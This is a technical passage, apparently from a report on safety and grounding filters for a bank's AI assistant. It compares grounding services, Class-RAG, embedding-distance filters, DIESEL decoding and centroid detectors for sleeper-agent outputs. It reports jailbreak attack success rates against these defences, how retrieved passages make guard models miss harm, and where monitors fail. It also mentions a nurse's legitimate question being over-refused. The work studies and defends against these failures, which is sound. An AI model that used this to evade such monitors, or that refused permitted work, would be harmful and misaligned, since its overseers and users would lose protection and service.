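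*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was almost equal (73.3% and 73.8%), but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a difference that matters more to an operator. Setting Astra to reason harder reduced Astra's rate only to 13.1%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93, so a bank with heavy traffic might accept Jev's higher miss rate, or at least reserve Astra for answers about money.

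GauntletScore misses fewer unsupported claims than the cheaper models it combines, but it wrongly flags more supported ones. Two decision models check every claim, and a general model also checks it unless both are confident that the source supports it. Over the eleven sets, the combination flagged 77.2% of unsupported claims and 18.1% of supported ones, compared with 66.6% and 10.9% for one of its decision models used alone.

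The combination improved most on the news summaries, where an otherwise accurate text often contains a single wrong detail. It flagged 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the decision model alone flagged 21. The combination was right about 15 summaries that the decision model alone got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. AI agents, not people, sorted these cases, but the result is consistent with what we would expect at the bank, where an answer may contain four correct sentences and a wrong charge.

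False alarms add up quickly when a filter checks every claim. In RAGTruth, only 7.8% of the claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of these but wrongly flagged 15.1% of the supported claims, so only about one flag in three was correct. The single decision model wrongly flagged 7.3% of the supported claims. At that rate, if errors were independent, a filter that blocked an answer after one flag would block 32% of fully supported answers with five claims. Errors within one answer are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the bank would still be wise to have flagged answers rewritten or checked again instead of blocking them.

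### Grounding checks as a cloud service

An operator can also pay for a hosted grounding check. AWS's service takes the source text, the user's question and the response, and returns two scores. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response answers the question. If the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, the response "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The service blocks a response when either score is below the operator's threshold.

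AWS offers the check in two versions. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for anything not stated in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases such as "Happy to help!" The Standard version tolerates these, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for both scores when responses are conversational. The same response can score differently in the two versions, so an operator who switches has to retest the thresholds. The service uses Classic unless the operator specifies otherwise, and an update that omits the version resets it to Classic, which could lower the scores of conversational responses.

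Length limits determine how much retrieval the operator has to do. AWS accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text and a response of up to 5,000. The source limit is enough for a bank's terms for one account, but probably not for all its products, so the bank would have to find the relevant documents first.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service with a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower mode that explains which parts are ungrounded and why. The service works best in English. A preview feature also corrects the answer. In Microsoft's example, the assistant gives an interest rate as 5%, the source has 4.5%, and the service changes the figure to match. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports Microsoft's warning that better agreement with the documents doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the search returned last year's terms,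 the feature could replace a correct charge with an outdated one.

Google's service returns a support score from 0 to 1 and the passages that support the answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes the score as a rough estimate of the fraction of claims that the supplied facts support, so a threshold on it has the weakness described above for long answers. Google designed the service to respond within 500 milliseconds, fast enough for a chatbot to call it on every answer. AWS and Microsoft give no error rates in the documentation for their checks. The bank could compare the services by taking a few hundred correct answers, changing one number or condition in half of them, and counting each service's errors.

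### Class-RAG and the library of examples

Retrieval-augmented classification is instead meant to reduce the need to retrain a classifier whenever the policy changes. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this type from Meta. The system has a library of safe and unsafe texts, each stored with its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. To classify a new text, it computes the text's embedding and retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. It puts the new text and all four examples in the prompt of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model generates one token, and the probability of "unsafe" is the risk score.

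At the bank, such a filter might pass "You can't lose money on this fund" because its training examples all contained the word "guaranteed". Staff could add the sentence to the library, labelled as violating, with the explanation that it promises an investment outcome. The next time the assistant wrote something like "There's no way this fund will fall", the search would probably retrieve the new example and add it to the classifier's input. The classifier's parameters stay the same. According to the Meta team, an update to the library takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining usually takes days or weeks.

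The team tested Class-RAG on prompts for image generators, not on responses from language models. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold and has a maximum of 1. With a library drawn from its training data, Class-RAG scored only 0.229 on an unfamiliar set of prompts. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised that to 0.791. Averaged over ordinary prompts and versions disguised with typing errors, extra spaces and similar tricks, the score was 0.235 with no added examples, 0.501 with 212 and 0.677 with all 1,691.

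An operator should probably expect smaller gains than these. The added examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, and every safe prompt in the unfamiliar set was a photo caption. Retrieved captions could therefore help the classifier recognise safe prompts by their style as well as their content.

To see how closely the classifier followed the library, the team swapped all the labels and removed the explanations. The classifier then flagged 99.5% of the safe prompts it had originally passed, but passed only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts it had originally flagged. The embeddings and retrieved texts hadn't changed, so distance alone didn't determine the verdicts. The team attributes the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which the examples couldn't override. Adding an example therefore works much better for forbidding something new than for permitting something the model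 already classifies as unsafe. The nurse who asks about overdose thresholds might still get no answer even if the hospital added a dozen examples labeled acceptable.

### Retrieving the policy itself

Later work retrieves rules instead of examples. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Contextual AI that looks up the relevant passages of a written policy and judges the text by them. In a case study on hate speech, the system was about as accurate as leading commercial ones, and it could cite the passages behind each verdict. The operator changes the policy by editing the document.

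A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard also applies a written policy, but its prompt includes the whole policy every time. Retrieval keeps the prompt short when the policy is long, but the classifier can't apply a rule or an exception that the search missed. The bank's rules on investment advice would fit in a single prompt, so the bank would gain little from searching them. It might gain more from retrieving past decisions on difficult cases, which are too numerous to include each time.

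### Harmless documents that change a guard model's verdict

Class-RAG trains its classifier to use retrieved text. Most guard models are not trained to do this, but they may still receive retrieved text, because a RAG system adds documents to the user's question and a program may pass the combined prompt to the guard. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects their verdicts.

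The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions and retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each one. Eight language models answered the questions with the passages in their prompts, producing 54,179 responses. Five models then acted as guards: three versions of Llama Guard and two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, given the same kind of instructions. Each guard judged every response twice, once with the plain question and once with the question and the passages. The response was the same both times, so the verdict should have been too. The researchers also ran the equivalent test on the questions alone.

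| Text judged | Average share of verdicts that changed | Range across the five guards | Share of changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Responses | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% |

The last figure for responses comes from only 150 changed verdicts, which the researchers labelled by hand. If it is accurate, the passages changed about 5.4% of the verdicts on responses from right to wrong and corrected about 3%. The net loss of accuracy is small, but most of the changes made the guard miss harm that it had caught without the passages.

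A guard's stability on prompts didn't predict its stability on responses. Llama Guard 4 changed the most verdicts on prompts but was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on responses. gpt-oss-20b was the second steadiest on prompts but the least steady on responses, where it changed 15% of its verdicts.

Longer prompts explain little of why the guards changed their verdicts when passages were added. A single passage caused most of the changes, and gpt-oss-20b changed 12.4% of its verdicts on responses with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Random passages also changed verdicts, but for four of the five guards, the share of verdicts on responses that changed was 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower than with relevant passages. Replacing the keyword search with an embedding search generally reduced the share of changed verdicts, but many still changed.

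One possible cause is that an encyclopedia passage pushes a guard towards "safe" whatever the question is. This fits the results for prompts in a set of 1,569 harmless questions, where about two thirds of the changed verdicts were corrections, because the guards stopped flagging questions that only looked harmful. But for responses to those questions, 62% of a small sample of changes were for the worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.

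The team tried two remedies. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason at length reduced its changes by about 0.5 percentage points on prompts and 1.5 on responses, but the smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore any retrieved documents reduced the changes on responses for all five, but for four of them it increased the share of changes on prompts that were for the worse.

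A simpler arrangement avoids the problem for most responses. The program can give the guard model only the user's original question and the response, and send the retrieved passages to the grounding check. AWS's service supports this with labels for each part of the input, and by default all its other filters skip text labelled as a grounding source.

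## Building an embedding-distance filter

An embedding-distance filter judges a response by distance alone, whereas Class-RAG and most grounding checks use a second model to judge it. To build one, the operator chooses a reference set, an encoder and a threshold. The filter splits long responses into pieces, scores each piece, and flags the response if any score crosses the threshold. No step requires training, so most of the work is choosing examples and setting the threshold.

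### The reference set

The bank can hold forbidden examples, approved topics or source documents. With forbidden examples, the filter flags a response that is too close to any of them. With approved topics, it flags a response that isn't close enough to any. With source documents, it flags each part of the response that is too far from every passage.

API gateways, programs that pass traffic between an application and the models it uses, offer filters with forbidden examples (deny lists) and approved topics (allow lists). Kong's *AI Semantic Response Guard Policy* describes a gateway that checks the finished response against both lists. Kong blocks a response that matches the deny list, even if it also matches the allow list. If the operator has set up an allow list, Kong also blocks any response that doesn't match an entry on it. The AISIX gateway follows the same rules, according to its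 documentation, *Semantic Screening Guardrails*.

A deny list misses violations that nobody thought to include, and an allow list blocks acceptable responses left out in the same way. AISIX's documentation gives an example allow list for a shop, made up of three customer questions about refunds, missing parcels and delivery addresses. It warns that short messages such as "ok, thanks" may resemble none of them. The bank's assistant would have the same problem with "You're welcome". An allow list also checks only whether a response is on a familiar subject, so an insulting answer about closing an account could pass.

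The examples for an output filter should look like responses. The forbidden question "How to hack into a system", from WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, works there because that product checks only prompts. A harmful answer might be a list of commands, whose embedding could be some distance from the question's. The bank should therefore list "You should put your savings into this fund" rather than "Which fund should I buy?"

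The operator should also check the filter's default rule for matching the list. By default, the filter in Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains*, which can check prompts and responses, passes a text only if it resembles every listed phrase. If the bank entered its forbidden phrases and kept the default, the filter would block nearly all acceptable answers.

### The encoder

Several products use a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default. It turns a text into 384 numbers and runs on the operator's own computer. Other filters call an encoder over the internet, and that call is usually the slowest part of the check. WSO2 estimates 100 to 500 milliseconds for the embedding and less than 10 milliseconds for the comparisons, even with many phrases.

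The gateway can store the embeddings of its examples, so it normally embeds only the new response. In AISIX, this takes one call to the encoder, or two after a restart or a change to the examples, because the gateway then has to embed the examples again.

The same encoder has to embed the references and the responses, since embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable. It also has to handle the customers' languages. The similarity between an English example and its French translation depends on the encoder, so a bank with French-speaking customers should test French answers separately.

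### Splitting long responses

A violating sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long response. Suppose the bank's assistant writes nine sentences about closing an account, each with the embedding (3, 4), and one that recommends shares, with the embedding (4, −3). If the embedding of the whole response were the average of the ten, it would be (3.1, 3.3). Its similarity to a forbidden example at (4, −3) would be 0.11, while the share recommendation alone would have a similarity of 1. Encoders don't compute an exact average of the sentences, but the other sentences in a long response still dilute the effect of the violating one.

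AISIX scores each of the user's messages separately because an unrelated conversation could dilute a short violation. But AISIX and Kong both embed the model's response as a single text. An operator who expects long responses should therefore split them before the check, or choose a filter that splits them.

Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* (2024) describes a validator, a ready-made check in the company's software library, that compares a response with its source documents. The validator splits the sources into passages and the response, by default, into sentences, then embeds them all. A sentence passes if its cosine distance to the nearest source passages is below a threshold. In the company's example, the sources contain three sentences about the sun. The validator passes a sentence that combines two of them and rejects one about Pluto's distance from the sun, which the sources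 don't cover.

This is a cheap grounding check, but it measures similarity and not entailment, so the bank's £25 error would pass.

Pieces that are too short, such as "I'd do that if I were you", can lose their meaning. Overlapping pieces of two or three sentences are a reasonable compromise.

### Five ways to compute the score

In the formulas, x is the embedding of a response or one of its pieces, r₁ to r_N are the reference embeddings, and cos is cosine similarity. The simplest score is the similarity to the nearest example:

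nearest-example score = highest of cos(x, r₁), …, cos(x, r_N).

Suppose the bank has two forbidden examples. One recommends a fund and has the embedding (1, 0). The other helps a customer hide income from the tax authorities and has the embedding (0, 1). The assistant writes a new fund recommendation, at (0.96, 0.28), and an acceptable explanation of how funds are taxed, at (0.6, 0.8). Their scores are 0.96 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.9 flags only the recommendation.

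Adding a forbidden example can raise this score for a response but never lower it, so the filter may flag more responses but will still flag every response it flagged before. The gateways' deny lists work this way because they block a response as soon as one example reaches the threshold.

The filter can instead compare the response with the centroid of the examples:

c = (r₁ + … + r_N) ÷ N, and centroid score = cos(x, c).

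Using the centroid takes one comparison per output however many examples there are, and a single odd example has less influence. But the centroid of unrelated examples may not resemble any of them. Here the centroid is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the fund recommendation a score of 0.88 and the acceptable tax explanation 0.99. Because the explanation scores higher, no threshold can flag the recommendation without also flagging the explanation. Computing a separate centroid for each kind of violation fixes this.

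A validator from Guardrails AI averages the similarities between a response and all the reference texts. If all the embeddings have length 1, this average equals the centroid score multiplied by the length of the centroid. That length is the same for every response, so the two methods rank responses in the same order and have the same weakness.

If the bank also has acceptable examples, it can subtract one centroid score from the other:

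difference score = cos(x, c_violating) − cos(x, c_acceptable).

Suppose the acceptable examples are mostly about tax and their centroid has the direction (0.28, 0.96). The fund recommendation now scores 0.88 − 0.54 = 0.34 and the tax explanation scores 0.99 − 0.94 = 0.05, which is the right order. But the forbidden tax example scores 0.71 − 0.96 = −0.25, because it is closer to the acceptable answers about tax than to the mixture of forbidden ones.

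For embeddings of length 1, the difference score is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, like the raw score of a trained encoder. The weights come from scaling both centroids to length 1 and subtracting one from the other. They depend only on the averages, whereas training would choose them to reduce errors on the labelled examples.

A nearest-neighbour vote also uses examples of both kinds, but it takes into account only the k examples closest to the response. In the distance-weighted version, each neighbour has a weight of one divided by its distance:

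risk score = total weight of the violating neighbours ÷ total weight of all k neighbours.

| Neighbour's label | Cosine distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 0.20 | 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 |
| Acceptable | 0.25 | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 |
| Violating | 0.40 | 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 |

The risk score is (5 + 2.5) ÷ (5 + 4 + 2.5) = 7.5 ÷ 11.5 = 0.65. If the acceptable example were at 0.20 and a violating one at 0.25, the score would be 6.5 ÷ 11.5 = 0.57, although two of the three neighbours would still be violating. A distance of zero would make the weight infinite, so the program adds a small constant to each distance or treats an exact match separately.

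The vote depends only on the relative distances. If the neighbours were three times as far away, at 0.60, 0.75 and 1.20, the risk score would still be 0.65, even though the response would hardly resemble any of them. The program should therefore set a maximum distance and send any response with no neighbours within that distance to another check.

Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the reference texts vary in each direction:

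Mahalanobis distance = √[(x − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − c)].

S is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings, which measures how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, each difference from the centroid is divided by the standard deviation in that position, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared results. Suppose the bank's approved answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first number and 0.05 in the second. A response that differs from the centroid by 0.1 in the first number only is at a distance of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. If it differs by 0.1 in the second number only, the distance is 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, because approved answers rarely vary that much in the second number.

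S is hard to estimate. For an encoder that outputs 384 numbers, S has 73,920 different entries, and with 384 or fewer examples it has no inverse. The operator can ignore how the numbers vary together and estimate only the 384 variances, reduce the embedding to a few dozen numbers, or add a small constant to each variance. A bank with 50 approved answers would do better to start with the distance to the nearest example.

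### Why a threshold works for only one encoder

AISIX doesn't supply a default threshold because similarity scores vary between encoders. In the earlier bank example, the approved answer at (3, 4) had a similarity of 0.96 to the withdrawal answer at (4, 3) and 0 to the share recommendation at (4, −3).

Suppose a second encoder produces the same numbers but adds a 5 to the end of every embedding. Each embedding then has a squared length of 50, so the similarities become 49 ÷ 50 = 0.98 and 25 ÷ 50 = 0.50. The order is the same, and the second encoder is just as good at telling the texts apart. But an allow list with a threshold of 0.47 would block the share recommendation with the first encoder and pass it with the second. Many real encoders give all their embeddings a shared component like this, though its size varies. Encoders can also rank the same texts differently by similarity, so no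 formula converts a threshold from one encoder to another.

The thresholds in product documentation vary widely. Guardrails AI's *Similar To Document* (2024) describes a validator that compares a response with one known good text, and Arize AI's *Arize Dataset Embeddings* (2024) describes a filter based on forbidden examples. The table gives all distances as similarities.

| Filter | Encoder | Threshold, as a similarity |
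|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, deny-list example | text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 |
| *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, allow-list example | text-embedding-3-small | 0.30 |
| WSO2, default | Operator's choice | 0.65 |
| Cloud APIM, default | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 |
| Guardrails AI, similarity to one document, default | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.70 |
| Guardrails AI, similarity to sources, default | paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.20 |
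| Guardrails AI, similarity to sources, example | paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 |
| Arize AI, default | Operator's choice | 0.80 |

An operator can easily make a mistake with Guardrails AI's source check because its default is far looser than its worked example. The default allows a distance of 0.8, so a sentence with a similarity of just over 0.2 to a source passes, while the example allows a distance of only 0.2. WSO2 recommends a threshold between 0.85 and 0.94 for most uses, but it also advises operators to start at its default of 0.65. It uses that default for encoders from several companies, which is hard to justify given how much their scores can differ.

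A threshold may not suit a different list or different traffic, even with the same encoder. AISIX's threshold of 0.47 only separates two test messages, one about the weather and one that tells the model to disregard its instructions. Responses can also score differently from prompts. AISIX therefore recommends testing the input and output filters separately and retesting after any change to the examples, traffic or encoder.

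A filter can also set a separate threshold for each forbidden concept. The check that comes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, does this. It embeds the finished image using CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in the same space. It then compares this embedding with those of 17 sexual concepts and replaces the image with a black one if its similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold. Three more concepts describe children, and a match with one of these lowers the other thresholds by 0.01. None of the concepts describes violence, so violent images can pass however accurate the encoder is.

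### What the gateways do with a response

To check a response, Kong turns off streaming, waits for the complete text, embeds it and searches a database of the listed examples. If Kong blocks the response, the application receives an error that doesn't mention the filter. AISIX also holds a streamed response until the check is complete. Customers therefore wait for the whole answer and then for the embedding.

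Unlike Microsoft's content filter, both gateways block the response if the check fails to run, although AISIX lets the operator change this. Blocking is safer for a bank, but a fault in the encoder's service can then stop the assistant from answering.

Both also have a mode that records matches without blocking anything, so the bank can see how real answers score before it blocks any.

The documentation for these gateways gives no error rates. Arize AI has published a test of its forbidden-example filter, but on prompts, not responses. The filter compares each text with pieces of about ten stored examples. It flagged 86.4% of 656 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and 14.0% of 2,000 other prompts. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 6.2, so at the bank's rate of one violation in a thousand, about 0.6% of flags would be correct.

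Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than the 2,000 prompts did, because those prompts involved role-play and resembled jailbreaks. The measured recall may also be too high, since the tested prompts may come from the same collection as the stored examples.

### Nearest-neighbour matching in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails uses nearest-neighbour matching to decide how a conversation should continue. The developer writes example user messages and groups them by intent. For the bank, "Can I take my money out early?" might belong to an intent called "ask about early closure". According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the program embeds each new message, finds the five closest examples and includes them in a prompt, and a language model then names the intent. If the developer has written a rule for that intent, the program follows it.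 Otherwise, the language model chooses the next step.

In this default arrangement, the embedding search only narrows the choice. The developer can also skip the language model, and the program then takes the intent of the closest example, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. This is faster, but a nearest-neighbour search returns the closest example however far away it is, so a message about the weather could receive the intent "ask about early closure". NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* lists a minimum similarity and a fallback intent to deal with this, but neither has a default value.

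*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's rival product, points out that the results depend closely on the reference data. If customers ask about early closure in a way unlike any of the examples, the program may apply the wrong rule.

This matching affects the response but doesn't check it. NeMo's built-in output checks are language models with written instructions, guard models, and detectors for personal data or malicious code. The bank would have to add its own embedding-distance check for responses. It would also have to change the streaming setting, because by default NeMo sends each piece of streamed text to the user before checking it.

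### DIESEL: steering the model token by token

Embedding distance can also influence the response as the model writes it. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that steers the model away from a list of unwanted concepts, written as short phrases such as "Fraud" or "Making Drugs". The method needs no training, and the operator changes the policy by editing the list.

At each step, DIESEL takes the model's five most likely next tokens. It adds each one to the response so far and embeds the five resulting texts with a small encoder of about 24 million parameters. The prompt plays no part in the embedding. Each token then gets a safety score:

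γ = 1 − highest cosine similarity between the text and any unwanted concept.

DIESEL combines this with the probability P that the model gave the token:

score = P + 15 × d × γ,

where d is the difference between the highest and lowest γ among the five candidates. The token with the highest score becomes part of the response. If even the safest candidate has a γ below 0.6, DIESEL stops and returns a refusal.

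Suppose the bank lists investment advice as an unwanted concept, and the assistant has written "The best place for your savings is". For simplicity, this example has only two candidates: "shares", with a probability of 0.70 and a γ of 0.50, and "cash", with a probability of 0.10 and a γ of 0.75. Then d is 0.25. The score for "shares" is 0.70 + 15 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 2.58, and for "cash" it is 0.10 + 15 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 2.91, so DIESEL selects "cash". If "shares" had a γ of 0.65, d would be 0.10, the scores would be 1.68 and 1.23, and DIESEL would select "shares".

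The difference in safety, d, counts twice, directly and through γ. The safest candidate ranks above the least safe one when 15d² is larger than the gap between their probabilities. A d of 0.26 outweighs any gap, while a d of 0.05 outweighs only a gap below 0.04. After 200 tokens, one more token will usually change the embedding very little, so d will be small. Re-ranking therefore probably has most of its effect near the beginning of a response, and later the filter has to rely on the refusal threshold.

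### How well DIESEL works and what it costs

Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL on the responses of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, under four kinds of jailbreak attack. They used Llama Guard 3 to identify violating responses. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no defence, then with DIESEL, and then, in brackets, with the best of four other defences.

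| Attack | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 93 → 22 (84) | 88 → 24 (78) | 91 → 35 (88) |
| AutoDAN | 61 → 19 (11) | 93 → 15 (50) | 69 → 19 (29) |
| DeepInception | 5 → 2 (0) | 44 → 12 (5) | 54 → 19 (33) |
| GCG | 7 → 5 (0) | 65 → 20 (0) | 90 → 40 (0) |

DIESEL beat the best alternative in six of the twelve cases, and its advantage was largest against the Adaptive attack. A filter that rejects prompts with improbable wording stopped every GCG attack, because GCG adds a string of near-gibberish to the prompt. The same filter did almost nothing against the Adaptive attack. All four attacks are older than DIESEL, so the results don't show how well an attack that targets DIESEL's encoder would work.

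The team also tested versions of the models that other developers had trained on data without refusals. Averaged over five categories of harm, DIESEL left 41% of the violating responses from Llama 3, 32% from Mistral and 47% from Vicuna. Putting one example of a refusal in the prompt, which adds almost no overhead, left 44%, 19% and 51%. DIESEL would let through far too many violating responses to be the only protection for such a model.

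The choice of Llama Guard 3 as judge probably favours DIESEL. Earlier tests showed that Llama Guard 3 misses many violating responses. Its categories also come from the same industry list of hazards as some of DIESEL's unwanted concepts, so DIESEL steers the model away from text that fits the judge's own definitions.

A response that Llama Guard 3 accepts can still be useless. In one example, a model that was asked for bomb-making instructions began to explain how to build a time machine from household items. In another, the response ended halfway through the word "hate". A customer would find a plain refusal clearer.

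The wording of the concepts made a large difference. On Mistral, AutoDAN succeeded in 80% of cases without a defence, 66% with 11 descriptions based on OpenAI's moderation categories, 36% with 12 long definitions from the hazard list, and 20% with 42 short terms such as "Scam" and "Weapons". With all three lists together, it succeeded in 8%. The full system also uses all three lists, but in the main results for Mistral, AutoDAN succeeded in 15% of cases against it and 93% without a defence, so the two tests probably used different prompts.

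Varying the number of candidates from 1 to 20 made little difference to DIESEL's safety or accuracy. With one candidate there is nothing to re-rank, so the refusal threshold may account for more of DIESEL's effect than the re-ranking does.

The team checked for side effects by testing the models on general knowledge, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The general knowledge and reading tests had 50 questions each, so 2 points is a single question. These tests barely measure performance on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where a distance filter is most likely to go wrong. For example, the bank's assistant needs to be able to explain how to recognise a scam, but "Scam" and "Fraud" are on the list of short terms.

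DIESEL increased generation time by 27% for Llama 3 and roughly doubled it for Mistral and Vicuna. RAIN, another method that adjusts tokens without extra training, took 9 to 23 times as long as normal generation. But DIESEL still adds much more overhead than the probes described earlier, which added a few per cent at most.

Although the encoder is small, it has to embed five texts for every token, and these texts get longer as the response grows. If it re-encodes the whole response each time, it has to compute 1,500 embeddings and process about 226,000 tokens for a 300-token answer, compared with 300 tokens for a filter that embeds only the finished answer.

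The method also works for policies unrelated to safety. With a list of 19 words such as "ghost" and "blood", it made 38% of a set of horror stories less frightening, as rated by a judge model. In a test with harmful prompts, it reduced violating responses in all six languages tested, and English concepts sometimes worked as well as translated ones.

Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that DIESEL can't remove a token once it has chosen it, so a harmless opening can lead to a point where every continuation is a violation. They also expect it to struggle with vague concepts such as misinformation, since a false statement may be no closer to the word than a true one. The bank's more basic obstacle is that DIESEL has to choose each token itself, which companies that rent out closed models rarely allow.

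## Where embedding distance fails

A distance filter works only if violating responses lie in a different part of the embedding space from acceptable ones. Often they don't, because the two kinds share a subject and differ only in a detail or a "not". Long texts are also harder to filter, because one embedding has to represent all of the content.

### Closeness to acceptable examples

A filter can store only acceptable responses and flag any output far from their centroid. This avoids the need for violating responses, which can be sensitive and difficult to collect. Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed such a distance score in 2025 to detect sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that this score can rank violating responses as closer to the centroid than acceptable ones.

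Suppose every embedding has length 1. The acceptable responses have the average a = (0.80, 0.10) and the violating ones have the average v = (0.85, −0.20). Any further numbers average zero in both groups. The score of a response x is its cosine similarity to the acceptable centroid, x · a ÷ |a|, where the dot means multiplying position by position and adding, and |a| is the length of a. A group's average score equals the score of its average embedding, so the gap between acceptable and violating responses is

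centroid gap = (a · a − v · a) ÷ |a| = (0.65 − 0.66) ÷ 0.806 = −0.012.

On average, the violating responses are closer to the acceptable centroid than the acceptable responses are. Both groups' averages have a large first number, perhaps because the two groups cover the same subjects. That number is slightly larger for the violating responses, and this small difference outweighs the larger difference in the second number.

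If the violating responses averaged (0.60, −0.20) instead, the gap would be (0.65 − 0.46) ÷ 0.806 = +0.236, and the filter would rank the groups correctly. The acceptable examples are the same in both cases, so the bank can't find out which case it is in by collecting more of them.

With examples of both kinds, the filter can score a response by x · (a − v), the difference of means. The gap is then

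difference gap = (a − v) · (a − v) = (−0.05)² + 0.30² = +0.0925.

A sum of squares is never negative, so this score can't separate the groups in the wrong direction on average. The two gaps are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable. A positive gap doesn't guarantee a good ROC-AUC, because scores can vary widely within each group.

### The centroid on real responses

Kadadekar tested both scores on English responses from three public collections, using four encoders. Two were small sentence encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the default in several of the products described earlier. The other two were Qwen2.5 language models, whose activations were averaged over each response to produce an embedding.

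A filter can do well on such collections by recognising which prompts tend to get violating responses. To prevent this, Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both acceptable and violating responses. From PKU-SafeRLHF, the study used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of each kind. People labelled both collections. The third, Aegis 2.0, provides weaker evidence because a panel of language models labelled it and its acceptable and violating responses aren't matched by prompt. The test sets contained 1,868 responses from BeaverTails, 3,486 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 948 from Aegis 2.0. None of their prompts appeared in the data used to set the centroids.

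The table gives the ROC-AUC for each score, as a range over the four encoders where the encoder matters.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the acceptable centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
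| Linear classifier on the embeddings | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

The acceptable centroid performed close to chance on the first two collections and clearly worse than chance on the third. In all twelve combinations of collection and encoder, it did worse than a classifier that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and list formatting. Reversing the score would help on Aegis but hurt on BeaverTails, and the operator couldn't know whether to reverse it without labelled violating responses.

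The embeddings do contain useful information, because the linear classifier trained on them with labels of both kinds had the highest ROC-AUC in every combination.

Kadadekar then set each threshold to give a miss rate of 5% on separate validation data. On the test sets, the miss rates ranged from 3.4% to 7.0%. The next table shows the share of acceptable responses that passed.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
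|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the acceptable centroid | 3.7–8.2% | 3.9–6.1% | 0.4–4.5% |
| Difference of means | 6.7–9.5% | 15.3–26.3% | 18.9–29.1% |

A filter that flagged 95% of responses at random would also have a miss rate of 5% and would pass 5% of acceptable responses. The acceptable centroid does about as well. The difference of means is better on two collections, but at best it still flags 71% of acceptable responses. Kadadekar recommends it only as a diagnostic, and no operator could use it as the sole filter at that miss rate.

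These results concern mixed collections of harmful content, where the two kinds of response cover the same subjects. Keeping the bank's assistant on banking is easier, since off-topic answers differ in subject by definition. The triggered responses in the work by Zanbaghi and colleagues were also on a different subject from the normal ones, which may be why the centroid looked promising.

### Matched prompts and unlabelled traffic

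Tests that don't match prompts across labels can make an embedding filter look much better than it is. Kadadekar compared the embedding of the *prompt* with two centroids, one for each label, without using the response. This reached a ROC-AUC of 0.679–0.731 on the full BeaverTails collection and 0.741–0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With matched prompts, the same method fell to 0.522–0.548 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. An operator can repeat this check by running a candidate filter on the prompts alone. If it still predicts the labels of the responses, it can score well on that test set by recognising subjects.

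Unlabelled traffic might seem a cheap substitute for violating examples. If a share p of the traffic is violating, its average embedding is m = (1 − p)a + pv, and so

a − m = p(a − v).

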